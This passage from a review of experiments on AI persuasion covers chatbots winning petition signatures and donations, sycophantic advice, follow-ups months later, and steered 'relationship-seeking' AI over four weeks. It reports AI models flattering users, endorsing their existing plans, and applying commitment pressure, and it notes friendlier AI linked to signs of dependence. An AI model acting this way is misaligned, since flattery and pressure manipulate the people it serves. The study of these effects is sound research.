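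The switching measure compares the promoted option with a rival instead of with cash, which avoids a weakness of the dollar offer in the e-book study. But participants couldn't keep this money, so their choice cost them nothing. They also couldn't keep the 25p in the second experiment, where they could direct it to the organisation, to GiveWell or to neither. The chat raised the organisation's share of choices in that experiment by 6.1 percentage points.

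### Effects on opinions and effects on signing

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the chatbots that changed people's opinions most also won the most signatures, as would be expected if chatbots win signatures by changing opinions. Across the 15 conditions of their first experiment, which combined five AI models with three kinds of instructions, there was almost no correlation between a condition's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing (0.05). In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was 0.18. The researchers conclude that research on opinions may be a poor guide to what AI can get people to do.

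Fifteen conditions are very few for estimating a correlation, and eight are fewer still. A standard approximation shows how much uncertainty this leaves. It converts the correlation r into

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of conditions. With 15 conditions, the standard error is 1/√12, or 0.29. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction from z = 0.05 gives a range from −0.52 to 0.62, and converting these limits back into correlations gives the first row below.

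| Experiment | Conditions | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 0.05 | −0.47 to 0.55 |
| Second | 8 | 0.18 | −0.60 to 0.79 |
| Both, if the true correlation is the same | 23 | 0.09 | −0.37 to 0.51 |

So the data make a very close link unlikely, but they fit a moderate positive correlation about as well as none. Random variation also pushes the measured correlation towards zero. Each condition in the first experiment had roughly 430 people, so its estimated effect on signing could be off by up to about 5 points either way. If the true differences between conditions were only a few points, this noise would hide much of any relationship.

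A correlation between conditions also can't show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed. Perhaps everyone the chatbots convinced signed, and the conditions differed mainly in how many existing supporters also signed.

The comparisons between particular instructions provide better evidence because each involves thousands of people. In the first experiment, telling the AI to provide facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for instructions drawn at random from a pool of 200. Yet both raised signing by about the same amount, 12 and 13 points. In the second experiment, providing facts was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for winning signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

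Every strategy in the second experiment raised signing by at least that much, even one that raised average support by only 0.02 standard deviations. A chatbot can therefore get many people to sign a petition while hardly changing the views they report.

One strategy had the AI lead people from shared values to stated intentions and then to explicit pledges, so that signing would seem consistent. This raised signing by 20.6 points. In the earlier model of a costly choice, such a strategy raises s, the value of pleasing someone or seeming consistent, but not necessarily v, what the act is worth to the person herself. Another strategy had people plan when and how they would act, which may help them do what they already wanted to do. It raised signing by 21.2 points.

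### Mobilising people who already agree

Hackenburg and colleagues found signs of mobilisation, which means getting people to act on a view they already hold. They compared people who had rated their support above 5 out of 7 before the chat with everyone else. Petition signing rose mostly among these supporters, while opinions changed mostly among the others. This analysis was exploratory, but a further check suggested that the pattern did not arise simply because supporters had little room to raise their ratings.

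Invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose that half the participants support a petition before the chat:

| | Signed after neutral chat | Signed after persuasive chat | Average support before persuasive chat | Average support after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 50% | 74% | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Others | 10% | 14% | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Everyone | 30% | 44% | 5.0 | 5.25 |

Signing rises by 14 points, and average support rises too. But persuasion doesn't explain most of the extra signatures, because 12 of every 14 come from people whose opinions didn't change. These people are probably sincere, since they already wanted what the petition asks for before they talked to the chatbot.

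The extra signatures from supporters could also come from slightly stronger preferences. Suppose that signing is as unpleasant as losing £1. Getting the petition's demand to the government is worth 90p to a supporter and 10p to somebody else, and the chatbot raises both values by 20p. Only the supporter now signs, even though both preferences grew by the same amount. Her rating may stay at 7 because that is the top of the scale. Still, the strategy that barely changed support makes mobilisation the more likely explanation for much of the effect.

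Costly choices can help show that people mean what they say, but they are seriously limited as a test of AI influence unless researchers also know what people wanted beforehand. Signatures from people who opposed a petition before the chat are much better evidence of change than signatures from its supporters.

### Raising money against professional canvassers

A chatbot can have a much larger effect on donations when instructed to ask for them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The researchers did not tell the 2,888 participants whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. After chatting for about ten minutes, participants could give any part of a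 £1 bonus to Save the Children.

Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3p and the canvassers by 6.6p. More people donated after talking with the AI than with a canvasser, and those who donated gave more. The effects on a new donation were no longer detectable about four and a half months later.

The AI's effect is more than four times the 4.9% of the bonus in the petition study. One likely reason is that the chatbots in the petition study were trying to win signatures, and the researchers asked about donations separately. If those chatbots had made people care much more about the cause, donations should probably have risen more even without the chatbots asking for them. But the studies also used different charities and AI models, so this comparison is only suggestive.

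A request alone can raise giving. In the dictator game described earlier, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth raised gifts by 15 cents out of a dollar by asking participants for a favour, without arguing that the recipient deserved the money. Much of the 21.3p may therefore have come from people obliging whoever was asking.

The canvassers' results make politeness a less convincing explanation. If politeness alone explained the AI's results, the canvassers should have done about as well, since they also asked for money and people are presumably at least as polite to a person as to a machine. But the AI may have been better at applying pressure. Participants rated it 12.6 points higher than the canvassers for drawing them into a commitment.

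Participants may also have learned something, because the researchers instructed the AI to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. If someone has always cared about sick children and now believes that £1 can do more for them than she thought, she has good reason to give more even though her preferences haven't changed.

### Advice from a chatbot with no cause to promote

When an AI has no instructions to persuade, people can find it convincing without donating more. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people entered a lottery for £97 and said how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Of the 572 people in the study, about 150 were advisers and roughly 423 made the donation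 decision.

| Adviser | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI | £25.80 | £21.90 to £29.70 |
| Another participant | £28.30 | £24.50 to £32.20 |
| None | £30.40 | £26.20 to £34.50 |

The differences between the groups could easily be chance. But people rated the AI's advice as 0.91 standard deviations more convincing than the human advice, a large difference, and rated the AI as more rational and trustworthy. Researchers who relied on these ratings might have concluded that AI advice was likely to have a large effect on donations.

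By a rough calculation from the reported figures, the true effect of talking with the AI instead of nobody could be anything from a fall of about £10 (a third of the average donation) to a rise of about £1 (about 1% of the prize). The result therefore doesn't rule out an effect of AI advice, but an increase like the one for Save the Children is very unlikely.

Maier and colleagues gave the AI no reason to seek a donation. They described the decision to it and asked it to stay on topic, and they gave the human advisers similar instructions. When the researchers asked the model directly how it would split the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, when it named a sum, it suggested about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. It also endorsed what people were planning to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. People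 can find an adviser very convincing because it agrees with them, and then do what they had already planned.

The £97 stake is also smaller than it looks. If the researchers drew a single winner from the 423 people who decided, each person's chance at the prize was worth about 23p. Promising an extra £10 would then have cost a participant about 2.4p on average, whereas the £1 in the Save the Children study was certain. Participants may not have thought about it this way, since people often picture the whole prize.

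### Flattery and opposed decisions

Averages can also hide opposite changes. If an AI made generous people more generous and selfish people more selfish, the average donation might not change. Many researchers worry that sycophantic chatbots, by agreeing with everyone, could push people further in whatever direction they already lean.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with about 1,500 Americans and 30 economic decisions, such as how much to give a stranger, invest in shares or contribute to a group fund. Each person made ten of the decisions. For each one, they first said which way they were leaning, then either talked with an AI for about three minutes or went straight to the decision. The AI was told to have a friendly conversation but was not told to promote a particular choice.

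The AI was clearly sycophantic. About 62% of the points it raised supported the way the participant was leaning, and it tended to agree with people and flatter them in every task. Yet it brought opposed decisions closer together. To measure this, Conlon and Schwardmann estimated

Choice = α + β₀ Up + β₁ (Chat × Up) + β₂ (Chat × Down)

Up is 1 for people leaning towards a higher choice, Down is 1 for people leaning towards a lower one, and Chat is 1 for people who talked with the AI. The change in the gap between the two sides is β₁ − β₂. After the chat, people leaning up chose 0.113 standard deviations lower and people leaning down chose 0.103 higher, so the gap shrank by about 0.22. The gap was 1.03 without a chat, so the AI reduced it by about a fifth.

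Contrary to this result, 82.3% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed predicted that a sycophantic AI would widen the gap. The survey drew their attention to sycophancy before asking for predictions, which may have made them more pessimistic.

Politeness towards the AI probably doesn't explain the smaller gap. The easiest way to please a chatbot that has praised a plan is to carry the plan out, but these people moved away from their plans. Information is a better explanation. In tasks with a correct answer, talking with the AI made people more accurate, and across all tasks the gap shrank more when the AI mentioned more facts. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it. When the researchers instructed the AI to help people feel confident about the choice they were leaning towards, the share of supporting points rose to 77% and the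 gap was nearly the same as without a chat.

At the end, the researchers picked one of each participant's tasks at random and carried out the decision made in it. In 24 of the 30 tasks, money or something else of value was at stake, often about $3, and the other six were hypothetical. Each decision had a one in ten chance of counting, so giving away an extra dollar cost a participant about 10 cents on average. Only one task showed a hint of a wider gap, a hypothetical question about the most people would pay for two bags of coffee. With 30 tasks, one such result could easily be chance.

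The evidence is weaker for moral decisions, which are the most similar to donations. In an analysis that used people's certainty instead of their choices for the three yes-or-no tasks, the gap shrank by 0.14 standard deviations overall but by only 0.07 in the eight moral tasks. Both the smaller figure and its difference from the result for the other tasks could be due to chance. Conlon and Schwardmann also warn that sycophancy may do more harm on subjects tied to people's identities, such as politics.

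They also tested whether people wanted to keep using the flattering AI by asking them, after each conversation, whether a later one should use the same chatbot or a different one. About 65% chose the same one, and the extra flattery lowered that share by 1.5 points, a borderline result. People also found the more flattering version slightly less useful and enjoyable. Kirk, Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that people reward flattery in short-term ratings.

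This choice had real consequences for only 1% of participants, and for only one answer each, so each answer had roughly a one in 600 chance of counting. Choosing the same chatbot never cost money. The choice is probably a slightly better measure than an ordinary rating, but much weaker than asking people to pay for another conversation.

### Stakes, goals and who pays

These studies differ in what the AI was trying to do, how much was at stake and who would bear the cost:

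| Decision | What the AI was trying to do | Who would bear the cost | Effect of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a petition | Win a signature | Participant, in time and privacy | 12.8 and 19.7 points more signed |
| Donate part of a £0.50 to £4 bonus | Win a signature | Participant | 4.9% more of the bonus |
| Leave raised money with the petition's organisation | Win a signature | Another charity | 11.3 points more did so |
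| Donate part of a £1 bonus | Raise donations | Participant | 21.3% more of the bonus |
| Donate part of a £97 prize | Give advice | Participant, if she won | 4.7% less of the prize, possibly chance |
| Make ten economic decisions | Have a friendly conversation | Usually participant, one time in ten | Gap between opposed choices 0.22 standard deviations smaller |

The AI's goal seems to matter more than the size of the stake. Donations rose most when the AI was trying to raise them, rose a little when it was trying to get something else from the same people, and did not rise when it was only giving advice. But none of these studies compared the same AI with and without a goal while keeping everything else the same, so differences in charities, countries and payment could explain part of the pattern.

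The £97 study also can't show that people resist AI influence when more money is at stake, because its AI wasn't trying to influence them. To measure the effect of stakes, researchers would need to vary them within one experiment, as the petition study did with its bonuses. But its largest bonus was only £4, and Hackenburg and colleagues describe the £1 donation in their later study as low-stakes too.

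The source of the money also matters, because many people may give away a bonus they have just received more readily than money from their own bank account.

### When a donation shows a preference

Like a purchase, a donation may reflect what the donor wants or her wish to oblige whoever asked. To learn which motive mattered, researchers have to offer her other choices. Suppose a participant gives Save the Children 20p more than she would have without the chat. The extra 20p could have at least three causes, and each predicts something different about what she will do next:

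| What the chat changed | Gift to Save the Children in an unrelated study | Gift to another children's charity |
|---|---|---|
| How much she cares about children in need | Higher | Higher |
| What she believes about Save the Children's work | Higher | Unchanged or lower |
| Nothing, and she gave to oblige the chatbot | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The second charity separates a new taste from a new belief about one organisation, which a single donation can't do. The test is imperfect because the chatbot may have taught her something about children's charities in general. She may also have a fixed charity budget, in which case giving to one will reduce her gift to the other even if she cares more about both.

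The switching measure in the petition study is a partial version of this test. More people left money with the petition's organisation instead of moving it to GiveWell, so the chat had probably changed how they compared the two. They may have come to care more about the petition's cause, come to think better of the organisation, or heard much more about one charity than the other.

Ruling out mobilisation requires a different check. An existing supporter may give more in both columns because the chatbot reminded her of something she already cared about. The most informative participants are those who declined to support the cause before the chat, both in a survey and with their own money. If one of them later gives to a different charity working for the same cause without being asked, politeness and mobilisation are both unlikely explanations.

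## Delayed checks: what remains after weeks or months

In most studies with delayed checks, AI conversations still had some effect on people's opinions weeks or months later, but much of the immediate effect had faded. The one follow-up that used real donations found no detectable effect.

### What a delay can separate

Agreement given out of politeness can fade with time. If someone tells a chatbot that it has convinced her to support basic income and she still supports it a month later, she probably wasn't just being polite.

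An answer that doesn't last is harder to interpret, because sincere preferences fade too. Someone can want to learn the piano in January, without trying to please anyone, and lose interest by March.

The eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues offers some evidence that changes in views can fade within days even when no one openly tries to persuade. Their chatbot slipped arguments about basic income into everyday conversations. People who used it were slightly more likely than the control group to think it was trying to persuade them, so politeness may have played some part, but probably a small one. The overall effect was 0.034 standard deviations. It was 0.059 among people whose conversations had given the chatbot an opening to mention basic income in the week before the final survey, and 0.099 among those with an opening in the last 24 hours. This comparison is only suggestive,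 because the researchers added it after the fact and people who happened to discuss money or work that week may differ in other ways.

The woman's support may also have lasted for other reasons. Besides wanting to stick to her earlier answer, she may remember the chatbot's claim that employment barely fell in one trial. In that case, her belief has lasted, but her tastes may never have changed. And if she signed a petition and agreed to receive the campaign's emails, those emails may have sustained her support. The chatbot would still be responsible for the lasting change, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude that ten minutes of conversation had been enough to produce it.

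### Five to ten months later

The longest follow-up comes from the project that compared an AI with professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. In three other experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had AI models and people argue for positions on ten British policy issues. The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, canvassers and champion debaters. Participants weren't told whether their partner was human. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes.

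In September 2026, the researchers invited everyone back, and 2,782 people from these three experiments rated the same issues again. These are the effects in points, compared with a control group that had chatted about something non-political:

| Persuader | Just after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later | 95% confidence interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
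| Human | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |
| Difference | 5.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.4 |

About 14% of AI's persuasive effect remained, with a confidence interval from about 3% to 26%. About 5% of human persuaders' effect remained, though the true figure could be zero. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that AI's effect faded faster. They had some reason to expect it would, because AI's long, rapid messages may leave people less time to think of objections, and opinions formed with less thought tend not to last as long.

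About four and a half months after their conversation, people from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus and could again give any part of it to Save the Children. The AI had originally raised 14.7p more per person than the canvassers. At the follow-up, the difference was 1.4p, with a confidence interval from −2.2p to 5.0p. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect by then.

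The effect on donations may have faded no faster than the effect on opinions. If 14% of the original 14.7p difference had survived, about 2p would remain. By a rough calculation from the confidence interval, the follow-up had only about a one in five chance of detecting a difference that small. However, the data make it unlikely that more than about a third of the AI's advantage over the canvassers survived.

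The second donation was also a different decision from the first. Somebody who gave 60p in the spring may feel that she has done her part, even if she still cares about the charity just as much. On the other hand, nobody spent ten minutes asking her for money this time, so if she gave in the spring mainly to oblige whoever was asking, she had no reason to give again.

### Were people still pleasing the researchers?

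Hackenburg and colleagues argue that people who had changed their answers only to please the researchers would be unlikely to show an effect months later. This is plausible, because such a participant would have to remember which side her partner had argued as long as ten months earlier, and participants in these experiments averaged about four conversations each.

But an effect of 1.9 points is so small that a minority could produce it. If one person in ten remembered which side her partner had argued and rated it 19 points higher to be helpful, the average would rise by 1.9 points. The follow-up repeated the original three questions about each issue, which could have helped people remember. It would still be surprising if that many people remembered and cared enough to change their answers by that much, so the argument is fairly convincing for the part of the effect that survived.

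It doesn't apply to the other 11 points. They may have been politeness that wore off or sincere opinions that faded. The comparison between AI and human persuaders allows a rough calculation, which does not appear in the paper, of how much could have been politeness. Suppose that politeness added the same amount p to both immediate effects, since participants didn't know who was human, and that it had vanished by the follow-up. Suppose also that the genuine effects, g for AI and h for humans, both shrank to the same fraction k. Then

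p + g = 12.9 and p + h = 7.3

kg = 1.9 and kh = 0.4

Subtracting within each line gives g − h = 5.6 and k(g − h) = 1.5, so k is about 0.27. That makes g about 7.1, h about 1.5 and p about 5.8. On these assumptions, nearly half of the AI's immediate effect and most of the human effect was due to politeness.

A very different explanation, that there was no politeness at all and both effects shrank to 14% of their initial size, fits the data about as well. The later effects would then be 1.8 points for AI and 1.0 for humans, both well within the confidence intervals. A single follow-up many months later therefore can't show how much of the immediate effect was sincere.

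### Who comes back

The 2,782 people who returned were about 69% of the roughly 4,055 in the original three experiments. This loss of participants, called attrition, can undo the benefit of random assignment, because the people who return from one group may differ from those who return from another.

Hackenburg and colleagues report that people returned at similar rates after talking with an AI and with a human. This is reassuring, but equal rates can hide differences in who left. Suppose that a persuasive chat changes nobody's opinion and that support averages 50 points in both groups. Afterwards, 5% of each group drops out. In the control group the dropouts are a random mix, so the average stays at 50. In the persuasive group they are strong opponents who found the chat annoying, with an average of 10 points. The average among those who return is then

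(50 − 0.05 × 10) / 0.95 = 52.1

The chat seems to have had a lasting effect of 2.1 points, slightly more than the effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found for AI.

The analysis adjusts for this problem using each person's views before the conversation. Researchers can't as easily adjust for people who drop out because of how they reacted to the conversation. If those who felt tricked into changing their minds stay away, the follow-up will miss the people most likely to have changed them back.

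Researchers often deal with unequal return rates by calculating bounds on the effect. Suppose that 73% of the persuaded group return but only 70% of the control group. Researchers can remove the most favourable answers from the persuaded group until the return rates match, then separately repeat the calculation removing the least favourable answers instead. The true effect for people who would have returned in either case should lie between the two results. But this assumes that the chat doesn't make some people more willing to return and others less. If it drives some people away and attracts equally many others, the return rates will match and researchers will have no answers to remove.

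AI's advantage over human persuaders held up when Hackenburg and colleagues calculated bounds and when they gave more weight to the kinds of people who were less likely to return. These checks support the 1.5-point difference between AI and humans more directly than the 1.9-point difference between AI and the control group. The researchers didn't preregister the follow-up, though they analysed it with the statistical models they had registered for the original experiments.

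### Earlier follow-ups

In the best-known earlier follow-up, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about a fifth, and almost none of that effect had faded two months later. The chatbot was correcting people's views of what had happened, so the result doesn't show a lasting change in preferences. The effect may have lasted simply because people remembered why the evidence for the conspiracy was wrong.

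Changes in political opinion have faded faster. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues contacted British participants a month after they had talked about a policy issue with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Between 36% and 42% of the effect remained among those who came back. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and before a Massachusetts vote on psychedelic drugs. About a third of the effect remained after more than a month. Facts and evidence were important there too, and without them the chatbots lost more than half of their persuasive power, according to PsyPost. Some of the lasting effect is therefore probably a change in belief.

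Velez and colleagues also tested a more direct conversation before their main experiment began. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view. These are the results of the follow-ups that reported both an immediate and a later effect on opinions:

| What people experienced | Delay | Immediate effect | Later effect | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
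| Chat praising social media | 3 weeks | 0.168 standard deviations | 0.101 | 60% |
| GPT-4o chat, first set of issues | 1 month | 8.8 points | 3.2 | 36% |
| GPT-4o chat, broader set of issues | 1 month | 9.0 points | 3.8 | 42% |
| Short message written by GPT-4o | 1 month | 6.1 points | 3.0 | 50% |
| Chat with various AI models | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 points | 1.9 | 14% |

The social media result may overstate how well opinions last, because people were still using the same chatbot in the same paid study three weeks later. They had as much reason to please the researchers as before.

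The comparison between the chat and the written message is probably the most useful one for detecting politeness. Some participants in the 2025 study only read a 200-word argument. The chat was 2.9 points more persuasive at first, but a month later its advantage had almost disappeared. We would expect this if politeness to the chatbot had added about three points to the initial effect. We would also expect it if conversation makes arguments more vivid for an afternoon, but people remember the same one or two arguments a month later however they heard them. By a rough calculation, the chat could also still have had an advantage of up to 2 points after a month.

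Politeness towards a chatbot should disappear within days or weeks, so a decline in the opinion change that continues after the first month is more likely to be forgetting. The share of the change remaining falls from around 40% after one month to 14% after five to ten months, which suggests that some sincere opinions did fade. The pattern is better described as a large part that disappears quickly and a small part that lasts than as a constant rate of fading, because losing 60% every month would leave only about 0.01% of the change (0.4¹⁰) after ten months. This comparison is rough because the studies used different models and participants.

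To trace the decline properly, researchers would have to follow the same people through several delays. Sheen (2025) did this with a GPT-3.5 chatbot that argued about free trade and legal kidney markets, checking participants after one, seven and eighteen weeks. The chatbot used four kinds of argument, and most of the changes lasted a week. At seven weeks only the arguments that told a story still had an effect, but at eighteen weeks the four kinds taken together still had one. An effect is unlikely to vanish and return, so the groups were probably too small to show which arguments last.

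### Two meanings of persistence

Some researchers measure persistence without directly comparing the persuaded and control groups at the follow-up. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), which tested AI conversations about the Kirk assassination, used an equation of this kind:

Later belief = a + b × (belief before the chat) + c × (belief just after the chat)

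The number c is a persistence coefficient. If c is 0.4 and two people start with the same belief, the one whose belief falls 10 points further just after the chat will be about 4 points lower at the follow-up. According to the study, c measures how well any immediate change lasts, whatever caused it, rather than the effect of the chatbot. It can be distorted by something that affects the answers just after the chat and at the follow-up but not the first answer.

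Suppose a participant works out from the chat what the researchers hope to find, and gives that answer both that day and a month later to be polite. Her answers raise the persistence coefficient, c, even though her belief hasn't changed, so a high c may reflect persistent politeness. Comparing the randomly assigned groups has the same weakness if only the persuaded group knows what would please the researchers, but it at least measures a difference that the chatbot caused.

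### Follow-ups in disguise

Researchers can reduce this problem by hiding the connection between the two surveys. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023) recommends an "obfuscated follow-up", a second survey that looks to participants like an independent study. Haaland and Roth had used this method in earlier research with a market research company whose members regularly received survey invitations. The invitation to the follow-up mentioned only the pay and expected length, and the two surveys had different consent forms. The second survey began by asking for age and other background details, as a new study would, and then asked about unrelated issues before reaching the questions that mattered. A post on the World Bank's development blog describes a version in which a different organisation carries out the follow-up and gives a different reason for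 it.

Nobody tries to persuade anyone during the follow-up, so people from both groups should be equally eager to please whoever is running it, unless they connect it with the earlier persuasion. A question about basic income would probably remind the woman of her chatbot if it came first, but would be less likely to if it came fifteenth in a survey about household spending.

Researchers could also randomly give half of the participants an open follow-up and half a disguised one. If the chatbot's effect is 5 points in the open version and 3 in the disguised one, about 2 points come from people recognising the study. But a disguise won't stop participants from remembering their earlier answers or the chatbot's facts. And if researchers explain the connection afterwards, as they probably should, they can't disguise another follow-up with the same people.

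A longer delay tests persistence better but makes it harder to find people again, so the best delay is a compromise. According to Haaland and colleagues, researchers who give people information usually wait one to eight weeks before following up, though one team waited a year. Several weeks is probably long enough to detect politeness, and waiting ten months mainly adds forgetting and attrition.

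### Reports of what people did

Researchers can use a follow-up to ask people what they have done since the conversation, as well as what they think. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with a representative sample of 2,302 British adults. Of those who talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, 75% later reported following its advice. When the researchers contacted participants again two to three weeks later, the advice had produced no lasting improvement in well-being compared with casual conversation.

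Following advice to change a diet or have a difficult talk with a partner can be much harder than giving up a £1 bonus. If three-quarters of people really did such things because a chatbot suggested them, that would be strong evidence of influence. However, the 75% figure is self-reported, and claiming to have followed advice takes no effort.

Self-reports can be badly wrong. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes a field experiment during the 2024 American elections in which researchers checked whether participants had voted and found that 28% had reported voting but had not. The experiment also measured donation choices and the videos people watched on YouTube. These records were particularly useful because 73% of respondents thought one purpose of the study was to learn how social media creators affect political attitudes.

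Even accurate reports wouldn't show how much the chatbot changed what people did. Chatbots often endorse what people already plan to do, as Maier and colleagues found with donations, so some of Luettgau and colleagues' participants may have followed advice that matched their plans. Their reports of following advice can't be compared with those of a control group that never received it. Researchers could instead ask both groups whether they had taken particular steps, such as applying for a job or seeing a doctor, and compare the answers.

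The lack of any lasting benefit is also hard to interpret as evidence about preferences. People may have followed the advice because they mistakenly believed it would make them happier, or they may have wanted something else. For example, a person can change careers to earn more for her children without expecting to enjoy the new work.

### Why a delayed choice should cost something

A rating taken a month after the chat is better evidence than one taken five minutes after it, but it still costs the woman nothing. She can tick "agree" because she vaguely remembers doing so before. If a disguised follow-up instead offers her $2 that she can keep or give to a group campaigning for basic income, staying consistent with her old answer means giving up the $2. She would have to care about consistency quite a lot to do that a month later, when nobody seems to be checking.

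The delayed choice is even more informative if the participant has never faced it before. Researchers could randomly assign half of the persuaded group to make the $2 decision right after the chat and the other half to make it a month later, with a control group for each. Everyone would decide only once. If the chat raised donations by 40 cents in the first half and 12 cents in the second, the effect would have faded by 70%, and nobody would have had an earlier donation to remember. The remaining 12 cents could still come from a lasting belief, so the follow-up should also ask participants what they think happened to employment in the trials and pay them for accurate answers.

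A small lasting change in support may shift ratings on a 0 to 100 scale but lead few people to spend money, so studies of delayed choices need large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 2p difference discussed above, Hackenburg and colleagues would have needed about six times as many people to return to their donation study.

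## Repeated exposure trials: what people give up to keep access

The experiments so far mostly tested whether a conversation changed what people wanted. Using something for weeks can also make people want it, even if nobody argues for it. Researchers can measure that want by how much people pay to keep access or demand to give it up. Two large experiments on the internet and social media show how this works without AI.

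### Free internet access in Beijing

China's government blocks many foreign news sites, but students can buy software that gets around the block. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, recruited 1,800 university students in Beijing and randomly gave some of them this software free for 18 months. Some of these students also received small incentives to visit Western news sites during four of those months. The researchers recorded which foreign sites the students visited.

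Free access alone changed very little. Nearly half of the students never used the software, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked news sites. The incentives had a much larger effect. After they ended, students still spent 435% more time on foreign news, and about 23% of those newly exposed to it eventually paid to keep their access. According to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for avoiding censorship, access cost $4.50 a month and the extra reading came to only 3.4 minutes a week.

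A student who pays for another month of access probably isn't doing it to please a researcher. But her payment doesn't show whether she has learned something about foreign news or developed a new taste for it. Chen and Yang favour the learning explanation, arguing that students had underestimated the value of uncensored news, and they found that exposure raised trust in foreign outlets. They compare this to Pascaline Dupas's finding that Kenyan villagers who once got a cheap mosquito net would pay more for one a year later, mainly because they had learned how useful it was.

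Greater trust is a change in belief, so it supports the learning explanation. But the students also became more sceptical of their government and more willing to act for change, and people who care more about politics may want more political news. Comparing the groups with and without incentives shows that use mattered more than free access. The comparison doesn't separate learning from taste, because reading the news could change both. Researchers could add a group that receives only an accurate description of what regular readers found valuable. If those students paid as much as the readers did, learning would be enough to explain the payments.

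### Paying people to leave Facebook

Researchers can also take something away and see whether people want it less. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Before and after the break, it measured how much money people demanded to give up Facebook. Those who had spent four weeks without it then valued it less, and they continued to use it less after the experiment.

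The break also raised people's reported well-being, so they may have learned that life without Facebook was better than they expected. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the usual estimates of what consumers gain from Facebook may therefore be too high. But four weeks away could also have weakened people's habit, and they would then demand less money to stay off Facebook even if they had learned nothing.

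The lower price therefore doesn't show whether people learned something or their tastes or habits changed. One way to tell is to have people predict, before the break, how they will feel during it. If they feel better than they predicted, they have learned something. If they predicted correctly and still demand less money afterwards, a weaker habit or a new taste is more likely. This test is imperfect too, since a weakening habit might make the third and fourth weeks easier than expected.

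### Liking and wanting over four weeks with an AI

Psychologists distinguish between liking something (the pleasure it gives) and wanting it (the drive to seek or continue it). These usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more while liking it less. Wanting in this sense also differs from preference, since a smoker may feel a strong drive to smoke and still prefer a life without cigarettes.

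In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could produce such a split. They recruited 2,028 British adults to talk with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal and emotional topics, and the other half British politics.

The researchers randomly varied how much the AI tried to build a relationship. A relationship-seeking AI joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had human experiences and acted as if it cared about the user. The researchers controlled this behavior with a "steering vector", a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity. They used five strengths, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (no change) to +1 (very friendly). Participants couldn't easily undo the steering by asking the AI to behave differently, which often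 works when a model has only been given written instructions. But the friendlier settings also made the model more sycophantic, so flattery may explain some of the effects.

These are the main differences between the two friendly settings and the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100:

| Measure | Average difference, in points | What happened over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | Difference fell from 11 to 4 |
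| How helpful it was | +0.2, possibly chance | Little change |
| Sadness that the conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, slightly faster with friendlier AI |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, slightly faster with friendlier AI |

People liked the friendly AI less over time, while one sign of attachment to it grew. Its lead over the cold AI in liking fell from 11 points to 4, but slightly more than half of that fall came from people warming to the cold AI. Liking for the friendly AI fell by only about 3 points.

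The growing sadness is also hard to interpret. Participants rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", and most of the rise came in the final week. In earlier weeks they knew they would talk to the AI again on Monday, but in the final week they were about to lose it. The rise may therefore reflect a bigger loss rather than greater attachment. The friendlier AI still produced more sadness on average, and the ending can't explain that difference because everyone faced it.

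Kirk and colleagues also classified participants by whether their liking and sadness rose or fell. About 23% liked the AI less and felt sadder to lose it, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependence. They estimate that using a friendly AI instead of a cold one raises this share from roughly 21% to 25%, or one extra person for every 23 users. Since so many people showed the pattern even with a cold AI, it is probably too common to be a good sign of dependence by itself.

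### Spending time to say goodbye

Participants could rate their sadness without giving anything up, so the researchers added a choice that had a cost. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took unpaid time, worth 20p a minute at the study's rate of £12 an hour.

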